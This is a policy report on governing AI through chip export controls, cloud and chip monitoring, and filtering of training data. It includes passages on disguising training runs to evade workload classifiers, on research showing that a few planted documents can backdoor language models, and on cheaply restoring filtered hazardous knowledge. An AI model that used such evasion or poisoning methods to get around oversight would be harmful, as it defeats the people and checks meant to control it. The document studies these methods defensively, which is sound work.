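Other countries are poor comparisons for China. France can buy all the chips it wants and its developers are further behind than China's, but France also has fewer engineers, less investment and a much smaller home market. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing China before and after October 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and companies everywhere then began to spend far more on AI.

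The controls also kept changing. Chinese companies stockpiled chips when they expected new restrictions, and a chip bought in 2023 can work for years. A model released in 2025 might therefore depend on chips bought under two or three different sets of rules. The Chinese government has also influenced demand. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, just after the US government had agreed to allow sales. If Chinese companies then bought fewer American chips, the Chinese government was partly responsible.

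The export controls almost certainly raised the price of compute for Chinese developers. These developers rented chips abroad, paid smugglers and tried to train on chips that worked less well, all of which took money or time. They would have had little reason to do so if they could have bought the chips they needed. Nobody has shown how many months of progress they lost as a result of the controls.

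The November rule might allow a somewhat better test, because it starts on a known date and affects renting more than other sources of compute. Researchers could see whether Chinese companies that relied on foreign data centres fall behind those with more chips at home. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and many companies don't disclose where they train their models.

### Governments and companies respond

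In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department presents the rule as closing a gap, saying that companies should not be able to use data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The announcement also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen one of the bureau's rules made this way.

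Nvidia has long argued that the controls help its Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the growth of Huawei's chip business gives it some weight. That growth also shows that the controls kept many Nvidia chips out of China, as intended. After the November rule, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

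Since 2022, Chinese officials have objected that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development. The latest rule appeared as President Trump left for a summit with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters noted that he often takes such steps before meetings with Beijing.

The five newly listed countries have to comply with a policy they didn't make. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), Singapore's government said it was talking to the US authorities about "trusted access" for its companies and did not condone the use of Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*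 (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements.

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports bankers' estimate that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled by 13 November, three days before the United States announced the rule. The estimate isn't a count of deals, but it suggests that investors react to the prospect of a control as well as to the control itself.

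### Denial and oversight

The US controls show that a government can use chips to affect AI development in other countries. They are meant to deny computing power to particular countries, not to oversee how developers build AI. Under the rule on rented chips, an exporter must first establish where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. BIS does not set standards for the customer's training data, safety tests or treatment of users. Chinese developers therefore need a licence, and European developers can rent as many chips as they can afford, regardless of how careful they are.

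The main distinction between uses is the exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than models that could help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. This makes sense for a security agency, but Cohen blames engagement-driven platforms for much of what is wrong with training data, so an authority with her priorities would probably start with the systems BIS exempted.

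The controls may still produce information that an oversight body could use. Exporters must investigate who owns their customers, report on chips sent to American companies in the five listed countries, and list some remote users when they apply to sell to China. These records could show who holds large amounts of compute abroad. They would show much less about developers in the United States, whose domestic purchases need no export licence.

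A safety policy that relied on export licences would also be exposed to trade politics. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government went from restricting the H20 to considering sales of a chip more than six times as powerful, although nobody had shown that the danger from AI had fallen. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to combining the denial of chips with oversight, because it offered them to foreign companies that accepted security conditions. It also created the first US export controls on model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS removed those controls in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the rule.

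## Feasibility studies: what cloud providers and chips can report

Under the export rule of November 2026, a licence can depend on who uses a chip remotely, so enforcing it requires a way to identify remote users. Compute thresholds raise a similar problem, because outsiders struggle to check the compute figures that developers report. Researchers have therefore studied whether cloud companies or chips could report who is using large amounts of compute and for what, without anyone reading customers' data.

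Most results on what cloud providers and chips can report come from feasibility studies. For example, a team might show that a method recognises training on eight chips running programs the team chose. At scale, the method would have to run for years on hundreds of thousands of chips, some owned by companies that want it to fail. None of the studies below has results from those conditions.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

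*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, compares cloud companies to banks, which already have to identify their customers, keep records and block some payments. It gives cloud companies four roles:

- Securer: protect models and data from theft. Ordinary precautions stop opportunists but probably not hackers working for a government.
- Record keeper: store information about who rented which computers and when. Cloud companies already do this.
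- Verifier: check customers' identities, and whether their activity matches what they declared.
- Enforcer: cut off customers who break the rules. Closing an account is easy, but a cloud company can't single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Cloud companies collect much of the necessary data anyway, to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Data | What it can show | Reliability |
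|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Customers can fake much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute a customer could have used | Very hard to fake |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Customers can disguise it, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each chip | The same, in more detail | As above |
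| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning, and from what | Cloud companies don't normally look at it |

Billing records set an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. At the paper's assumed utilisation of 34 percent, about 40,000 H100s rented for 90 days could perform 10^26 operations. The paper estimates around 60,000, which seems too high given the H100's top speed. Billing records can't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or ran weather simulations.

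A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. The paper argues that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, the developer would need more than ten companies to keep each share below it. This argument was more convincing in 2024. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was only five times the 10^26 threshold, so six companies would be enough.

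Companies that run their own data centres are harder to oversee. Google would be reporting on itself, and Amazon would be reporting on Anthropic, which it partly owns. The paper suggests whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these cases. It also says American cloud companies would probably run into trouble with European privacy law if they reported on European customers to the US government. They could instead report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US.

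### The customer checks proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. The rules would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the ultimate owners of a business, and to report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A government advisory committee had already criticised universal checks of this kind as ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for privacy and American companies' competitiveness. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends careful checks on the few customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model, including American customers, whom the proposal left out. It takes no position on universal checks.

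The department had not finalised the rules when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty in January 2025. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still described checks by cloud companies as something that might matter if export law came to cover cloud access. The November rule has since introduced some of these checks in a different way, by requiring chip sellers and data centres to investigate who controls their customers.

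Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough know-your-customer (KYC) checks as moderately effective. Software can search company filings for hidden owners before a sale, but it can't monitor what the buyer does afterwards.

### Telling training from everyday use

Training uses about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, because it also has to calculate how to correct the weights. This extra work affects the chip's power draw, temperature and memory use.

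Early tests were promising. One classifier, trained on records from a university computing cluster, told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that researchers mostly ran the test programs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the largest of the newer trials, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, once a second, over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work.

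With those error rates, most alarms would be false if hidden training runs were rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are hidden training runs. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so 97 percent of its alarms would be false. The company could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training runs. It could also first use billing records to rule out customers with too few chips to matter.

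Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier to recognise the disguises. Detection was lowest, at between 43 and 87 percent, when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a trick that the new version hadn't seen. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, but these tests used at most eight chips, while a leading developer uses tens of thousands.

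All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. A customer renting a chip usually can't alter them, but the company that owns the chip might. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to the power supply of an H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

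They also tested four disguises. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would be very expensive in a run that takes months but might not deter someone running a small job.

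Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip. To apply their method, an authority would need to install probes on site and protect them from tampering. The newest trial, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also measured an H200. Metering a whole building would be simpler, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that other work can be misidentified as training from power readings. Five test loads with a rhythm similar to that of training were classified as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm from a meter could justify a closer look, but it would be weak evidence for a penalty.

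### Estimating where a chip is

Location is an easier question than use, because physics limits how far an operator can cheat. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a reply that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which gives a simple bound:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is probably below 1,000 kilometres.

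A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. With several servers, an authority can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. GPS is more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

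In one trial, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) checked round-trip times from a rented machine against 11 false locations around the world. The times ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true location.

Timing can't verify a chip's location if a different machine responds in its place. Chips identify themselves with a secret key, which a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment might be able to extract. Tee and Happel (2026) propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test of 24 H200s, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one reading, and every time from the better of two.

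But each reading took about 2.9 seconds. A 1 percent variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of more than 4,000 kilometres, so the method would need far steadier timing before it could locate anything. Tee and Happel say the method needs more research, including tests on many more chips and at different temperatures.

The standard version, with keys, is much closer to use. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is less optimistic. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that advocates have paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings.

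CSET's researchers still prefer signal timing to the alternatives, and would use physical inspections to follow up leads. One of them told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they ran more than 10 million simulated scenarios and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The simulations are more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting how many chips either would find, since nobody knows how many smugglers there are or how they would adapt.

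Avellar and Grunewald note that timing also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

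### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appeared in MIT Technology Review and is repeated in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to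 the magazine.

The Chip Security Act gained support in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. By 8 December the House had added the act to its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

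Nvidia itself has started to require location checks. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it said that foreign "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use the tool so that BIS could audit where their chips were.

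This could produce the first evidence from large-scale use. But Nvidia decides which customers to include, and it has a commercial interest in finding few problems. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch", so a manufacturer could apparently still add one.

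Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would create new security holes and burden trusted American companies. He prefers better vetting of customers and closer supervision of resellers. Supporters of tracking answer that timing gives only a rough location and doesn't expose the data on a chip. For data centres cut off from the internet, the bill allows on-site audits instead. Hoefer's alternatives are worth having, but much of the smuggling happens after the customer has been vetted and the chips sold.

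### Signed reports from secure hardware

In a process engineers call attestation, a chip can also use the key that identifies it to digitally sign a report. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips with built-in meters that would record how much computing each chip had done. An authority could then add up the signed readings instead of relying on the developer's own total.

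Attestation could also protect privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure device that would measure its distance from a trusted server and report only that it was in an allowed area. A more ambitious version would let a developer prove that it had left a certain dataset out of training without revealing the data it did use. This would require a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into.

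Nvidia's H100 already has such an environment, and some cloud companies offer it to customers. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* found that nobody had fully validated it for proving facts about training. Nvidia also didn't design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, as Tee and Happel point out. The environment is better suited to a cloud company checking its tenants than to a government checking a cloud company.

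Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need more protection before an authority could use it to monitor a chip's owner. The owner must be unable to alter the readings, replace them on the way to the authority, or swap the monitoring software for a more lenient version. Even then, a signature on the readings would show only that they were genuine, and the classifier could still misclassify them.

### A register of chips

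A location check is of little use unless someone knows where the chip is supposed to be, so IAPS suggests combining signal timing with a central register.

Keeping a chip registry up to date would be difficult because Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times it changes hands. This body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

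BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, not what is in the customer's data centre today. Its Validated End User programme for data centres is the closest thing to a working register. Approved sites must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS has also made one type of approval conditional on being able to verify that chips haven't left the intended country, and it names signal timing as a possible method.

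Extending this to every exported AI chip would take staff that BIS doesn't have. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully close the gap. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. A new register would also be incomplete from the start, because the owners of smuggled chips have a strong incentive not to enter them.

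## Experiments: does removing training data remove a capability?

Unlike checks on chips and cloud customers, rules on datasets apply to the training data itself. They can prevent harm only if that data shapes what the model can do. Researchers test this by training two models in the same way, except that they leave a chosen kind of material out of one model's training data.

Few people outside the large companies have run these experiments, because they have to train every model from scratch. Stella Biderman of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford the experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

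### Filtering out hazardous biology

In the most detailed public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Biderman and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. Developers can't monitor or block what people do with their copies, so any safeguard has to be in the model itself.

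The filter worked in two stages. An AI model first drew up a list of 6,178 terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A program searched every document for these terms and accepted those with fewer than two, or 91.6 percent of the main dataset. A small classifier then read the remaining documents and rejected those it classified as likely to contain hazardous knowledge. The whole process added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

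The word list is crude, with terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98 percent of the target documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The team compared an unfiltered model with several filtered ones. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. This was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a short final phase on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5 percent. The team repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same amount.

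To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 percent on the original set, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each option separately. Guessing at random scores 25 percent on both versions.

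| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Continuing everyday situations | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

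The strong filter reduced the model to guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, the filters removed only 40 to 50 percent of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The remaining margin may partly reflect tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect affected some of their other results.

The general scores hardly changed, except that the score for predicting a passage's last word was seven points higher with the weak filter. Removing virology data is unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two in the table may well be due to chance.

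### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers that the filter was meant to remove. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid the post-training safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

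The 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of text is small, but expect attackers to struggle to find suitable material. The text they used themselves came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. If they are right, a filter protects a model only while the missing material is hard to get.

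The filter also fails if someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts how a trained model processes chosen topics, made the models much worse at using such text. But no combination of safeguards held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that explains a difficult paper to a beginner still helps them.

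### Other language models

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on other tests. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The company did not give the models' size or test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

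Its results also suggest that an authority couldn't approve a filter by testing only the filter and not the model trained on the filtered data. The classifier that was best at sorting test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers combined it with a smaller one in a two-step filter. The two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. This may be because the test documents, which were AI-generated, were too different from real web pages.

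Rathi and Radford (2026) later found, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that two kinds of filtering both worked better on larger models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed only medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but lost little ability in other subjects, with a slight drop in biology.

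Their results on durability are less encouraging. In their largest models, undoing word-level filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Undoing document-level filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 5 billion parameters and covered subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened on the removed subjects as the models grew, and stayed small on the others. However, the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

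The researchers also tested what happens when a developer can label only half of its data. Filtering then achieved little. On the removed subjects, the filtered model was as good as the unfiltered one had been 85 percent of the way through training. They propose instead steering each hazardous subject into a separate module that the developer can switch off. With half the labels missing, a model trained this way, with the modules switched off, was only as good on those subjects as the unfiltered model had been 60 percent of the way through training. A single training run could also produce a version with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a model of commercial size.

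### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of text. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without sequences from viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training restored some of the missing ability, though they had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

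Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made the missing comparison for protein models by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers measured the rank correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left other proteins unaffected. One viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the drop, and some other families showed almost none.

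Here too, filtering had more effect on larger models. The unfiltered models improved on both viral and other proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Over the same range, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much on viral proteins and 99 percent as much on other proteins.

But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The most expensive case took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/4,000 of the EU's lowest compute threshold, so it would go undetected under any compute rule now in force. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models.

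One finding does support controls on data. The models had to see sequences from a virus family to perform well on that family, and removing some families from the training data had little effect on performance on the others. An authority could therefore restrict data on a few dangerous families without making models much worse at the rest.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of models trained without toxic text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen such text. They suggest that a model can learn precise facts only from the few documents that contain them, but needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

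This counts against Cohen's proposal to keep distorting platform content out of training data, because the racist output she hopes to prevent is a behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the studies filtered out toxic text, while she wants to exclude whole types of source. Nobody seems to have tested her approach by training a matched pair of models.

### Grading biological data by risk

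If an attacker needs the missing data, an authority could restrict access to it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each level would add controls on who can obtain a dataset. The paper cites more than 100 researchers who endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

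A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

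Public bodies do a lot to distribute this data. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information runs the open virus repository from which Wei and colleagues collected more than ten million sequences. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that US guidance on federally funded research favours repositories that are as open as the law allows, with security that matches the sensitivity of the data. But Pannu says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Funders could fill this gap by requiring grant recipients to apply the proposed levels. That would work best for new data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that have been public for years.

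Another option is to restrict access to the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes grading biological models by risk and verifying their users. Like Hadfield's off-switch, this would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

### Objections and replies

Restrictions could slow useful science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposed levels would have worked in the first days of the outbreak, when vaccine developers needed the new virus's sequence at once and a committee might have wanted to grade it first. Supporters reply that the restricted set would be small and that governments should review it regularly. An emergency exemption would also help if it were written in advance. Filters are easy to undo, which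 is an advantage here because a laboratory with permission to use the data could add it back to a protein model for less than $80.

Filtering also requires someone to decide what is hazardous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, warns that a keyword filter can remove text about a historical event as easily as text about a pathogen, and that more advanced classifiers can remove a viewpoint. If a government filters a public dataset, every developer that trains on it inherits the gaps, perhaps without knowing. Viral sequences are relatively easy to filter, since a rule can follow the biological classification of viruses. Text is harder, as suggested by a list of warning signs that includes "bioinformatics". Expert panels may make better decisions about what to filter, but only legal limits on which subjects can be filtered would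 stop a government from adding political ones.

Synthetic data offers a way around a filter, because a developer could leave out every hazardous paper and still train on text from a model that was trained on them. The filter can screen this text too, but the traces that remain may be enough to teach the capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved as an unanswered question. However, O'Brien and colleagues cite a small proof of concept in which a student model distilled on filtered data did not acquire the knowledge that had been filtered out. An inspector would therefore need to know which model generated the synthetic text and what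 that model was trained on.

The most serious doubt is whether these results hold for much larger models. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 3 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below every legal threshold and less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The trend so far favours filtering, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. They would still filter, because a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more to detect.

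Some leading developers filter their training data. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged success. An authority could ask for results from pairs of smaller models, one filtered and one unfiltered, like those Anthropic published. It would be unreasonable to make a company train a second frontier model just for comparison.

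### Planted data

If the contents of a dataset shape a model, anyone who can add to the dataset can influence the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A small number of planted documents was enough to alter a model's behaviour, and about the same number worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack. The planted documents in these tests had a harmless effect, making the models produce gibberish in certain circumstances.

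Spot checks would probably miss such documents. If someone planted 300 of them in a dataset the size of O'Brien and colleagues' main one (410 million documents), an inspector who read 100,000 at random would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing even one.

Dataset security has to prevent people from adding or changing material without permission, as well as from stealing it. An authority could require developers to record where each document came from, confirm that nobody has altered it since they collected it, and limit which staff and suppliers can edit the dataset. Public datasets need the same protection, because a document planted in one would reach every developer that trains on that dataset.

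## Audits: what companies disclose about their training data

An authority that wants developers to filter their data, or protect it from planted documents, first has to know what they train on. Two laws now make developers publish some of this information. The EU AI Act requires a training-data summary for each general-purpose AI model, and California's AB 2013 requires a similar statement for generative AI systems. Researchers have audited these documents but haven't been able to compare them with the datasets, which remain secret.

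### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a model's training content. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty covers open-weight models and every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model looks up while answering a user.

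The form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date of its newest data, describes the languages covered and ticks a size range for each type of content. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. In the second part, the developer lists its sources:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
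| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the most-used domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on any, and from which products |
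| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description, for example of data labelled by people |

EU copyright law lets owners opt out of text and data mining. In the third part, the developer must explain how it respects their choice and how it removes illegal content.

The list of domains could reveal the most. A developer ranks every domain it crawled by the amount of content it took and publishes the top 10 percent. A company that crawled 20 million domains would have to name 2 million. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up with the same crawl would name only 1,000.

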